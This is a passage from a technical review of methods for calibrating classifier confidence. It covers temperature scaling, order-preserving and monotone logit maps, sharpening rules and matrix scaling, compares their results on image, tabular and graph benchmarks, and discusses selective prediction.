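The usual remedy is to remove the shift before applying the map. This can be done in several ways, and they aren't interchangeable:

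| Step before cubing | Confidence for (3, 2, 0) | Confidence for (1, 0, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Subtract the maximum | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Subtract the mean | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Standardise | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Use log-probabilities | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Subtracting the maximum sets the top logit to zero and makes every other logit the negative of its gap to the top. Cubing then widens gaps above 1 and narrows those below 1, so softmax becomes more confident when the top class leads all others by more than 1, but can become less confident when the lead is smaller.

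Standardising an input's logits subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This gives the logits of all inputs a similar range, with no value above $\sqrt{K-1}$, which makes it easier to choose the settings of a power or a clamp. MixedNUTS standardises logits before applying its own three-parameter map. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the original scale. The logits (3, 2, 0) and (0.3, 0.2, 0) become identical, although the first prediction has a confidence of 0.71 and the second only 0.38, so a later map applied only to the standardised logits cannot distinguish them.

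Log-probabilities avoid that loss. They can replace logits in temperature scaling without changing the result, but not in a nonlinear map, as the table shows. A reported power or exponent is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states what it was applied to.

Mixtures of temperatures need no correction for shifts in the logits, since each component is already shift-invariant. Scaling by an input-dependent temperature is shift-invariant only if the network that computes the temperature is too.

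### Maps that keep the order by construction

Elementwise maps treat each logit separately. Rahimi and colleagues describe the much larger family of order-preserving maps, in which the new value for one class can depend on the logits of all the others. They define a map as order-preserving if $z_i > z_j$ exactly when the new value for class $i$ is larger than the new value for class $j$, and $z_i = z_j$ exactly when the new values are equal. This condition is stricter than preserving the predicted label, because it also preserves the top two classes, the top three and so on.

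They prove that every continuous map of this kind has the same structure, which is also a recipe for building one:

1. Sort the logits from highest to lowest.
2. Replace each gap between neighbours with a new gap, which must be positive if the old gap was positive and zero if it was zero.
3. Choose any value for the lowest class and add the new gaps from the bottom up.
4. Return the results to the original class order.

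The logits (2, 5, 1), sorted from largest to smallest, are 5, 2 and 1, with gaps of 3 and 1. A map that multiplies the first gap by 0.5 and the second by 2 changes the gaps to 1.5 and 2. If the smallest logit is set to 0, the new logits are (2, 3.5, 0) in the original order. The second class still leads, but by less, and the third is further behind the first. Setting the smallest logit to another value wouldn't change the softmax output, because it would shift every logit equally.

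In practice, Rahimi and colleagues multiply each gap by a positive number that a neural network computes from the logits. If these numbers are constant and equal, the map reduces to temperature scaling. The network takes the raw logits as input, so adding the same constant to every logit can still change the result. Giving it only the gaps would prevent this.

They also consider a restricted version whose network takes only the sorted logits as input. This version treats all classes alike, so swapping the logits of two classes swaps their new values. That leaves much less to learn from a small calibration set. Elementwise maps are a special case of this version.

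The constraint matters in practice. Rahimi and colleagues also fitted ordinary neural networks that were free to reorder the classes, which lowered one classifier's accuracy by 33 percentage points on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

For the elementwise version, they needed a neural network that computes an increasing function. They used a method from Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. A function increases if its slope is positive everywhere, so the network computes the slope and the method integrates it:

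$$F(x) = \int_0^x s(t)\,dt + b.$$

Here $s$ is a neural network whose last step makes its output positive, and $b$ is a constant. For example, if the slope were 0.5 below zero and 2 above it, $F$ would halve negative logits and double positive ones. The rest of the network can have any design, so the method can approximate any smooth increasing function.

The integral rarely has a formula, so a computer estimates it from the slope at several points, which makes the map slower to fit and to use. The guarantee applies to the exact integral, but an estimate from too few points can fall as $x$ rises. Wehenkel and Louppe note that functions that change abruptly need more points.

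An older approach builds an increasing function from a network whose weights are never negative. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates the difficulties of this approach with the function $\cos(x) + x$. With ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, such a network can only learn functions whose slope never falls, so it can't fit $\cos(x) + x$. Replacing ReLU with an S-shaped function removes that limit, but the network then learns very slowly. The paper proposes a variant that keeps ReLU and learns faster than either of these networks.

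### A penalty instead of a guarantee

Zhao and colleagues avoid integration altogether. Their Invertible Logits Transformation applies a small, ordinary neural network $f$ to each logit. During fitting, they train a second network $g$ to undo the first, and add a penalty when it fails:

$$\text{log loss} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl(g(f(u_r)) - u_r\bigr)^2.$$

The reference points $u_1, \dots, u_R$ cover the range of logits in the calibration set. The standard settings are 100 points and $\lambda = 0.01$, and the penalty starts after 100 steps of fitting. Afterwards $g$ is no longer needed.

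The method relies on the fact that a continuous function on an interval has an inverse only if it always rises or always falls. If it rose and then fell, two inputs would give the same output, and the input could not be recovered from the output. An always-falling $f$ would reverse the ranking of the classes and greatly increase the log loss, so fitting should avoid it.

This makes an increasing function likely but doesn't guarantee it, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Because the penalty has limited weight, a small dip in $f$ may add less to the penalty than it takes off the log loss. A dip may also go unpenalized because it lies between two of the points where the penalty is computed. The penalty doesn't cover logits outside the calibration range.

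In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate rose from 4.52% to 4.69% with 5,000 calibration examples and no penalty. The penalty brought it back to 4.52%. With 500 calibration examples, the error rate was 4.88% for 5 reference points, 4.55% for 25 and 4.53% for 100. Starting the penalty earlier or later than the standard 100 steps gave an error rate of 4.54%.

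A map that keeps every predicted label can't change the error rate, so the differences in error rate show that at least one of these settings changed some labels. The differences are tiny for the larger numbers of points, but they seem to conflict with the paper's statement that every experiment preserved accuracy. Even an unchanged error rate wouldn't prove that no labels changed, because new mistakes and new corrections can cancel out.

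The paper suggests checking the labels afterwards in safety-critical uses. Because $f$ takes a single number, users can also tabulate it over the range of logits and check whether it ever decreases.

The main benefit is speed. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fitting took 73 seconds on one processor, compared with 570 seconds for the integration method. Transforming 10,000 predictions took 0.5 seconds instead of 3.9. The fitted functions also show that the need for sharpening varies by dataset. On CIFAR-10, $f$ compressed the high logits, which reduced confidence. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it stretched positive logits relative to negative ones, which sharpened the predictions.

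### An exponential rule for probabilities

Bentdal, Blaser and Tai (2026), in *Propagate, Then Sharpen*, use a nonlinear map for a different purpose. They sharpen predictions between rounds of averaging, so that the averages come out differently. Their rule multiplies each probability by an exponential of itself and rescales:

$$p_k^* = \frac{p_k\,e^{\eta p_k}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta p_j}}.$$

The strength $\eta$ is zero or positive, and setting it to zero leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rule is equivalent to adding $\eta p_k$ to logit $k$. It uses only the probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't affect the result.

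To see that it keeps the ranking, compare two classes:

$$\frac{p_i^*}{p_j^*} = \frac{p_i}{p_j}\,e^{\eta(p_i - p_j)}.$$

If class $i$ starts ahead, the exponential is at least 1, so the class stays ahead by at least as large a ratio. If the two classes tie, the exponential is exactly 1, so they stay tied.

The rule changes the odds most between the leading classes and barely changes them between classes with tiny probabilities. With $\eta = 4$, the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.92, 0.06 and 0.01. The leader's odds over the runner-up rise from 2.7 to 14.6, while the runner-up's odds over the third class rise only from 2.7 to 5.0. Halving the temperature would raise both to 7.4.

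Bentdal and colleagues also prove how much confidence one step can restore. Suppose the leading class has a confidence margin $\mu > 0$. For every other class, the ratio of its new probability to the leader's is at most $e^{-\eta\mu}$. Adding up these ratios over the $K - 1$ other classes gives

$$p_{\text{top}}^* \ge \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-\eta\mu}}.$$

To guarantee a confidence of $q$, it is therefore enough to choose

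$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{(K-1)\,q}{1-q}.$$

With ten classes and a margin of 0.1, this bound guarantees a confidence of 0.9 at $\eta \approx 44$. A smaller $\eta$ is enough in practice, because the bound ignores the lead that the top class already has in the ratio $p_i/p_j$. The bound holds whether or not the top class is correct, so a large $\eta$ makes wrong predictions confident too.

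The rule comes from an optimisation problem. For a candidate distribution $u$, Bentdal and colleagues define the cost

$$\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p) + \frac{\eta}{2}\Bigl(1 - \sum_k u_k^2\Bigr).$$

The first term penalises distance from the original prediction and the second penalises uncertainty. The second term is concave, so it never rises above its tangent at $p$. Replacing it with that tangent gives a simpler objective, whose minimiser is $p^*$. Applying the rule once therefore never increases the original objective, so the sum of squared probabilities never falls.

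### Sharpening between rounds of averaging

The method applies to items with links between them, such as research papers that cite each other. A trained classifier gives each item its class probabilities, and the method refines these without changing the classifier. In each round, every item's probabilities become a weighted average of its own, its neighbours' and the classifier's original output for that item. The sharpening rule then acts on each item separately. It never changes an item's label directly, but it changes what the item contributes to the next average.

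The paper shows why this can matter with an artificial example of two groups of nine items. Each item is linked to every item in its own group and to one item in the other. The first group belongs to class 1, to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.9, and the second belongs to class 2, which gets only 0.6. In each round of averaging, the original output has a weight of 0.1, and 90% of the remaining weight goes to the item's own group.

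Without sharpening, the confident group gradually converts the other one. The second group's probability for the wrong class rises from 0.400 to 0.445, 0.477 and then 0.501, so all nine items have the wrong label after three rounds. With $\eta = 4$, they stay right forever. If every item gives its correct class at least 0.6, one round of averaging leaves it with at least

$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times (0.9 \times 0.6) = 0.546.$$

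Sharpening raises 0.546 to 0.635. That is above 0.6, so the same argument applies to the next round.

However, this argument holds whether or not the second group's labels are correct. If those items really belonged to class 1, sharpening would have preserved mistakes that averaging alone would have corrected.

Bentdal and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets in which linked items mostly share a class. The classifier saw each item's features but not its links. In one condition, they also added heavy random noise to the features after training. They tuned each averaging method separately. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent:

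| Method | Clean features | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 67.45 | 41.95 |
| Averaging logits | 74.93 | 56.34 |
| Averaging probabilities | 76.06 | 59.15 |
| Averaging and sharpening probabilities | 76.63 | 60.24 |

The paper's main gains, 1.71 and 3.90 percentage points, are measured against APPNP, a standard method that averages logits. Most of each gain comes from averaging probabilities instead of logits. Sharpening adds 0.57 points on clean features and 1.09 under noise. Turning sharpening off without retuning the other settings lowers accuracy under noise by 5.31 points, but this overstates its value because those settings were chosen to work with sharpening.

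Sharpening matters more when there are many rounds of averaging. Repeated averaging makes all the predictions in a connected group alike, unless the original output keeps some weight. With that weight at zero and clean features, going from 2 rounds to 100 lowered accuracy by 33.8 points for averaged logits, 31.2 for averaged probabilities, and 2.2 with strong sharpening ($\eta = 200$). When the original output had a weight of 0.1, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for averaged logits and 0.9 for the sharpened version.

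The benefits depend on the data and the classifier. Under heavy noise, the full method did 1.21 points worse than averaging logits on one of the nine datasets, a large network of products. It made almost no difference under noise on two other datasets, whose linked items often belong to different classes. For classifiers that already used the links, it beat averaging logits by an average of about 0.4 to 0.5 points on clean features and 0.9 to 1.2 points under noise. On some datasets, tuning turned sharpening off in more than half of the runs.

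The method also worsened calibration. Under heavy noise, it had higher log loss and ECE than averaged logits. Fitting a temperature to the final probabilities brought its log loss below that of averaged logits without changing any predicted labels, but its ECE remained higher.

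## Calibration experiments on held-out data

A map with more parameters than temperature scaling can fit the calibration set more closely, but only a test on held-out data shows whether the extra parameters help. Most studies test on new examples from the same source as the calibration set, which is the easiest case for a fitted map.

### How one temperature became the standard

Later studies followed the method Guo and colleagues used in 2017. They trained networks on image and document datasets, fitted several maps to held-out examples and compared the results by ECE. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s was well calibrated. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

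They then varied one part of the design at a time. ECE grew with the network's depth and width. Batch normalisation, which stabilises training by rescaling values inside the network, made calibration worse although it slightly improved accuracy. Increasing weight decay, which penalises large weights, kept improving calibration well past the amount that was best for accuracy. In one training run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same test images got worse.

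Dividing the logits by a single temperature often worked better than any other correction tested, including methods with many more parameters. This suggests that much of the overconfidence was uniform, so one factor could remove it.

Matrix scaling is the most flexible of these methods, and it overfits when there are many classes. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, compares it to adding another fully connected layer to the network. In their paper on structured matrix scaling, Berta and colleagues measured the overfitting on several networks, including a ResNet-110. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, matrix scaling uses 110 parameters and lowered log loss by 0.146, almost the same as temperature scaling's 0.149. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling uses 10,100 parameters and raised log loss by 35.4, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.602. An increase that large means matrix scaling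 often gave the true class almost no probability.

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, saw a similar pattern with a 101-layer network. Matrix scaling worked well on CIFAR-10, but its fitting procedure failed to converge on CIFAR-100.

### A learned curve on three image datasets

The Invertible Logits Transformation of Zhao and colleagues applies the same small network to every logit, so its number of parameters doesn't depend on the number of classes. They compared it with ten other methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using the 50-layer ResNet-50 for the two CIFAR datasets and the 152-layer ResNet-152 for ImageNet. The table shows averages over five runs with 5,000 calibration examples:

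| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 ECE | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 3.09% | 11.88% | 12.83% | 0.87 |
| Vector scaling | 0.91% | 4.96% | 10.94% | 2.40 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.89% | 4.05% | 12.83% | 0.87 |
| One temperature | 1.69% | 4.67% | 2.77% | 0.75 |
| Mixture of temperatures | 1.64% | 2.72% | 2.79% | 0.75 |
| Input-dependent temperature | 0.69% | 2.59% | 2.66% | 0.74 |
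| Integrated monotone network | 0.66% | 2.48% | 0.56% | 0.67 |
| Invertible Logits Transformation | 0.60% | 1.67% | 0.39% | 0.67 |

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and constant. The integrated monotone network is Rahimi and colleagues' elementwise map. Matrix scaling matches the uncalibrated network on ImageNet because the chosen fit barely changed the predictions.

With only 500 calibration examples for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the new map still reached an ECE of 0.98%, and the integrated network reached 1.46%. Methods that fit each class separately did far worse than leaving the network alone. ECE rose to 43.44% for vector scaling and 33.46% for isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function for each class.

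On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues also tried five other networks, including a vision transformer. The new map had the lowest ECE on all five, averaging 2.41%, compared with 3.08% for input-dependent temperatures and 5.18% for a single temperature. However, each of these figures comes from a single run.

The two curved maps perform about equally well. Their log loss is the same to two decimals on all three datasets. Their ECEs on ImageNet differ by 0.17 percentage points, while the standard deviations between runs are 0.11 and 0.18. With 25,000 calibration examples, the integrated network had a very slightly lower adaptive ECE, which is computed with the same number of predictions in each bin. The study therefore gives good evidence that a curved map can calibrate these networks better than a single temperature, but little evidence about which curved map is best.

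Some of the advantage may come from the average level of an input's logits rather than from correcting confidence. Softmax discards this average, but both curves act on raw logits, so their outputs can depend on it. Centring the logits before fitting would show how much this matters, but the paper's ablations don't include that test.

### Temperature fits that probably failed

Temperature scaling got worse on ImageNet when it had more data:

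| Calibration examples | Mean ECE | Standard deviation over five runs | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.89% | 4.59 | 0.77 |
| 5,000 | 2.77% | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 25,000 | 6.87% | 5.60 | 0.80 |

This is very odd for a method with one parameter. Five thousand examples are plenty to estimate that parameter, and the log loss has only one minimum, so a working search would find it.

Some of the searches may never have moved away from $T = 1$, which would explain these figures. If two of the five runs with 25,000 examples stayed at the uncalibrated ECE of 12.83% and the other three reached 2.8%, the mean would be 6.8% and the standard deviation 5.5. One such failure with 500 examples would give a mean of 4.8% and a standard deviation of 4.5. The log losses fit the same pattern.

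The CIFAR-100 result probably has the same fault. Its standard deviation is 4.08, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to one run in which the fitted temperature suited the logits badly. But the mixture of temperatures didn't have this problem, although it includes a single temperature as a special case. If one run stayed at the uncalibrated 11.88%, the other four averaged about 2.9%, and the new map's advantage over a properly fitted temperature would be about 1.2 percentage points instead of 3.0. The ImageNet result with 5,000 examples varies little between runs, so the comparison of 2.77% with 0.39% isn't affected.

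Berta and colleagues found that the original 2017 code for temperature scaling didn't always converge. On their tabular datasets, it raised log loss by 0.028 on average, whereas a sound implementation lowered it by 0.015. The original code has since been corrected, but older comparisons that used the faulty version may understate how well temperature scaling works.

The vector scaling baseline may also be too weak. In *CalArena*, vector scaling did much worse on ImageNet when fitted to raw logits than when fitted to log-probabilities, and the raw-logit version never improved on the uncalibrated network. Zhao and colleagues fitted their maps to logits, which may partly explain vector scaling's poor result.

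### Settings chosen by looking at the answers

Several methods in the study have settings, such as the size of the small network and its activation function. Zhao and colleagues write in the main text that they chose these settings by a search on the calibration set, but in the appendix they write that they picked the settings with the lowest ECE on the test set. If the appendix is right, the reported figures are the best of several attempts on the test set and overstate how well the methods would do on new data.

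This would favour the two curved maps and the input-dependent temperature, because the single temperature and the mixture have no settings to choose. It is unlikely to explain the whole advantage on ImageNet, where the curved maps lower log loss from 0.75 to 0.67 and runs differ by 0.01 or less. But it could easily explain a difference as small as the one between 0.56% and 0.39%.

ECE is also a poor guide for choosing these settings. On CIFAR-10, removing the penalty that keeps the new map increasing raised the error rate but barely changed ECE, which was 0.92% with the penalty and 0.94% without it. With 500 calibration examples, applying the penalty at 5 points instead of 100 also raised the error rate but lowered ECE from 1.17% to 0.86%, so choosing the setting with the lower ECE would have led to more errors.

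### What a low ECE can hide

ECE does not measure how well a classifier separates the classes, so a map can lower it by discarding information. Histogram binning, for example, groups predictions into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there on the calibration set. This is close to what ECE measures, but it erases all differences within a bin. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, histogram binning cut ECE from 3.09% to 0.99% but doubled log loss from 0.20 to 0.40. Isotonic regression, which also produces steps, nearly halved ECE on ImageNet, to 6.84%, but raised log loss from 0.87 to 2.97. Its lowest step can give the true class a probability of zero, which log loss penalizes heavily.

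*CalArena* found the same conflict on a much larger scale, in 832 experiments on two-class tabular data. Histogram binning with bins holding equal numbers of examples reduced ECE more than any other method, by 2.44 percentage points. But it ranked last on accuracy and on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes.

Chance also limits how precisely a test set can measure calibration. If a bin holds 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 80% and a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy will still differ from 80% by about 1 percentage point on average. ECE adds up the absolute values of these gaps, so they can't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier will have an ECE above zero on a finite test set. Small differences between methods whose ECE is already well below 1% therefore mean little.

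*CalArena* ranks methods by how much they lower the Brier score. A map that uses only the probabilities can't reduce refinement error, so any improvement must come from better calibration, and any loss of information worsens its score. A map of raw logits can use information that the probabilities no longer contain, so its improvement may not come from calibration alone.

### Matrices with penalties

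Structured matrix scaling, by Berta and colleagues, can still correct errors that are specific to particular classes, but it limits overfitting by fitting the matrix in two steps:

1. Fit a single temperature, so that logits from different classifiers have a similar scale.
2. Fit a matrix and a constant for each class on top. Penalties pull the matrix towards the identity and the constants towards zero. The penalties are stronger when there are more classes and weaker when there are more calibration examples.

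With little data, the result stays close to temperature scaling. A simpler version, structured vector scaling, drops the matrix entries that link one class to another.

They tested both on 65 tabular datasets with more than two classes, using seven types of model and three test splits, for a total of 1,365 experiments. The table shows average changes, where negative numbers are improvements:

| Method | Log loss | Brier score |
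|---|---|---|
| One temperature | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
| Matrix without penalties | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0089 | −0.0023 |
| Structured vector scaling | −0.0174 | −0.0034 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |

In a test that counted each dataset once, structured matrix scaling had significantly better log loss than every other method, while scaling by a single temperature was not significantly better than no calibration. Dirichlet calibration, which also fits a matrix with a penalty, might have done better if the penalty had been tuned for each dataset, as its inventors recommend. Berta and colleagues used a fixed default because tuning would have been too slow.

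On image datasets, structured matrix scaling improved only slightly on temperature scaling for most networks. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, it lowered log loss by 0.608, compared with 0.602 for temperature scaling. The exception was LeNet-5, a small, older network, where it lowered log loss by 0.273, compared with 0.134 for temperature scaling. The matrix would need about a million parameters on ImageNet, so the tests there used only the vector version, which lowered log loss by 0.002 more than temperature scaling for both networks.

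These ImageNet results look very different from those of Zhao and colleagues, whose curves improved on temperature scaling by 0.08. Both studies used a ResNet-152, but temperature scaling lowered log loss by 0.047 in one and 0.12 in the other, so the two copies of the network were miscalibrated to different degrees. The gain from a richer map seems to depend on how the network was trained, so a result for one copy may not apply to another.

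### The largest comparison

*CalArena* covers nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. Its main measure is the win rate, the share of competing methods that a method beats on the Brier score. Structured matrix scaling had the highest average win rate on problems with more than two classes. On image datasets other than ImageNet, its win rate was almost 0.95, compared with below 0.2 for the uncalibrated models. Unpenalized matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely improved on scaling with a single temperature. The four people who wrote *CalArena* also developed structured matrix scaling, so the results don't independently confirm its advantage. But they published their code and the models' predictions, so others can check the ranking.

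On ImageNet, where the matrix methods were too slow to run, the mixture of temperatures beat nearly every other method. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the mixture clearly lost to both curved maps. *CalArena* doesn't resolve this because it omits the order-preserving maps of Rahimi and colleagues, which were too slow for the full benchmark, and the Invertible Logits Transformation.

Win rates also don't measure the size of an improvement. On eight datasets with recent tabular models, the best method lowered the Brier score by only 0.0003 on average, and using a single temperature raised it by 0.0002. The changes were this small because the models were already very well calibrated.

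For two classes, the best methods were variants of Platt scaling, which can shift the log-odds as well as scale them. One variant adds a squared log-odds term, which in theory is needed when the two classes have different spreads.

### Where steps beat a temperature

*CalArena* found that smooth maps generally beat maps with steps, but other studies describe cases where steps do well.

The usual way to apply isotonic regression to many classes is to fit one function per class and then divide the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. The fit takes no account of this division, which can spoil the probabilities it has just corrected. Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, instead fit one function shared by all classes and include the division in the loss. Their method, NA-FIR, never reverses the order of two classes,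 although its steps can make them tie. They compared eight options, including no calibration, on seven image and text datasets. The table shows some of the average ranks across models, where 1 is best:

| Dataset and measure | NA-FIR | One temperature | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, log loss | 1.0 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, ECE | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet, class-wise ECE | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
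| Food-101, log loss | 2.5 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| YR (text), log loss | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

NA-FIR had the lowest log loss for every ImageNet model and ranked first on five of the seven datasets. A single temperature won on Food-101, a set of food photographs, and matrix scaling won on YR. The winner can also change with the measure. On ImageNet, a temperature wins on class-wise ECE, which checks the probabilities of every class separately. Ranks, like win rates, don't show how large the differences are. *CalArena*'s creators found no public implementation of NA-FIR, so they left it out.

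*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested calibration on a standard dataset for predicting which telephone customers will leave. Isotonic regression was best for four of the five models. Temperature scaling failed on tree ensembles trained with class weights, which penalize errors on the rarer class more heavily. The paper attributes the failure to predictions that cluster at two levels. Another likely reason is that class weights shift all the probabilities towards the rarer class, which temperature scaling can't correct. With two classes, it always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, even if the true frequency there is 0.3. Platt scaling has a constant term that can correct such a shift, and it halved ECE on the two worst-calibrated models.

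Step functions also work better with plenty of data. Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, calibrate models that label each pixel of an image as object or background. Each pixel counts as an example, so even 50 images supply a very large calibration set. The paper's error bounds account for the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label and so carry less information than independent examples would. In its experiments, histogram binning with the same number of pixels in each bin outperformed other methods applied after training.

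### Choosing when to stop training

Calibration can also affect which version of a network to keep. Developers often stop training when log loss on held-out data stops falling, but that loss includes calibration error, which temperature scaling can mostly remove after training. In the training run that Guo and colleagues describe, accuracy kept improving after log loss had started to rise, so stopping at the lowest loss would have produced a less accurate network.

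In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues propose fitting a temperature after each pass through the training data and stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest. That loss estimates refinement error. They report lower test loss with this rule across several types of network and data. A temperature is useful here because it is quick to fit, though a richer map might estimate refinement error more closely.

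### When the best correction is to sharpen

The networks in the 2017 study were mostly overconfident and needed temperatures above 1. Hekler and colleagues found that newer image classifiers can be underconfident and need temperatures below 1. Zhao and colleagues report an ECE of 12.83% for ImageNet. ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error, but their fitted curve sharpened the ImageNet predictions, which suggests underconfidence.

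Graph neural networks, which classify linked items using each item's neighbours as well as its own features, are another case. Huang (2026), in *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation*, notes that earlier studies found them to be underconfident. Huang tested two types of network, GCN and GAT, on seven graphs, using 5% of the items for calibration. The table shows log loss for some of them:

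| Graph and network | No calibration | One temperature | A temperature for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.629 | 0.564 | 0.558 |
| Cora, GAT | 0.592 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 0.395 | 0.367 | 0.359 |
| Computers, GCN | 0.428 | 0.428 | 0.385 |
| Photo, GCN | 0.286 | 0.288 | 0.278 |

On Cora and Pubmed, both collections of research papers, a single temperature gives most of the improvement that separate temperatures do. On Computers, a graph of products sold by Amazon, a single temperature doesn't lower log loss, although separate temperatures lower it by 10%. This can happen when some items need sharpening and others need flattening, because a single temperature can only sharpen all of them or flatten all of them.

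Huang's method computes each item's temperature from eleven measurements, including the confidence of its prediction, how far that prediction agrees with its neighbours', and its distance from the nearest training example. The method has only twelve parameters, and a penalty pulls it towards a single temperature when the calibration data don't support anything more complex. Where it did use separate temperatures, it usually sharpened the most uncertain predictions more than the others. On the Computers dataset, it flattened predictions that were more confident than their neighbours' and predictions for items three or more links from any training example.

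These adjustments mostly went in the right direction on new data. Huang divided the test items into 246 groups and found a rank correlation of 0.67 between each group's adjustment and the error left by a single temperature. On average, the method lowered log loss by 1.8% relative to a single temperature. Temperatures based only on the entropy of an item's own prediction lowered it by 0.68%, so most of the benefit came from information about the graph that the logits don't provide.

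Huang had changed the design after seeing early test results, which could have biased these figures. To check, Huang froze the code and, before testing on four new graphs, wrote down a prediction that the method would have a lower log loss than a single temperature in at least four of six main comparisons. Its loss was lower in all six. Among 13 options, the method ranked first on both log loss and the Brier score, but its average rank on ECE was 8.17.

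## Confidence in use: abstaining, prediction sets, changed data and language models

People and programs use a classifier's confidence to make decisions. A clinic might send doubtful scans to a specialist, or ask for a short list of possible diagnoses instead of one. ECE averages over all predictions, so a low value doesn't guarantee that these decisions will go well. The decisions can depend on how inputs rank by confidence, on a few difficult classes, or on data that differ from the calibration set.

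### Answering only when confident

A selective classifier answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, leaving the input to a person or another system. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. As *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) explains, performance measured this way depends only on how well the confidence score ranks inputs by their chance of being answered correctly.

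Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of inputs. If its confidence were higher on every correct answer than on any mistake, it would make no errors at any coverage up to 80%, and at 90% coverage one answer in nine would be wrong. If its confidence had nothing to do with correctness, about 20% of its answers would be wrong at every coverage. Calibration doesn't distinguish these cases. A model that ignores its input, like Flach's, can have a perfect ECE, but no confidence threshold can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

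Applying a strictly increasing function to the confidence itself keeps the inputs in the same order, so the curve doesn't change. Histogram binning can make the curve worse by erasing the order within each bin. Temperature scaling can make it better or worse, because it can reorder inputs when there are three or more classes.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, looked for the best confidence score that can be computed from the logits alone. They tested more than 20 methods on 84 ready-trained ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images to tune each method and 45,000 to test it, and repeated this for ten random splits. They summarised each risk-coverage curve by the area under it, rescaled so that classifiers with different error rates can be compared:

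$$\frac{\text{area} - \text{area for a perfect order}}{\text{error rate} - \text{area for a perfect order}}.$$

The error rate appears in the denominator because it is the area for a random order. A perfect order therefore scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

The method that did best on average replaces softmax confidence with a normalised top logit:

$$s(z) = \frac{z_{\text{top}} - \bar z}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}.$$

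Here $\bar z$ is the mean of the input's logits, and $p$ is a number tuned on the labelled images. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to all the logits, so the score can also be computed from log-probabilities. Dividing by the norm cancels their scale, so changing the temperature beforehand doesn't change the score. The score can rank inputs, but it isn't a probability, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right.

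The table shows the rescaled area for two of the classifiers, where lower is better:

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, $T = 1$ | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax confidence, $T$ chosen by log loss | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Softmax confidence, $T$ chosen by the area | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the two highest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Top logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
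| Normalised top logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

EfficientNet-V2-XL is very accurate, but its softmax confidence was nearly useless for deciding when to abstain. Its error rate never fell below 5%, however few inputs it answered, and at low coverage the error rate rose as the threshold became stricter. With the normalised logit, the same network reached a 2% error rate while answering 55.3% of inputs. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, softmax confidence already ranked inputs well, and the normalised logit made the ranking worse.

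Underconfidence seems to be the main cause of these poor rankings. Cattelan and Silva found that networks with high softmax confidence tended to rank their inputs well, while those with more evenly spread probabilities could improve the most. They suspect the problem comes from training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full certainty.

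With 1,000 classes, small probabilities on the unlikely classes add up. If 990 classes get 0.0005 each, together they hold almost half the total, and small changes in this tail can outweigh the difference between an easy image and a hard one. Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail. At very low temperatures, the probability outside the top class is roughly $e^{-g/T}$, where $g$ is the gap between the two highest logits, so confidence ranks inputs by that gap alone. This explains why, for EfficientNet-V2-XL, using the gap scores almost the same as using confidence at the temperature chosen by area.

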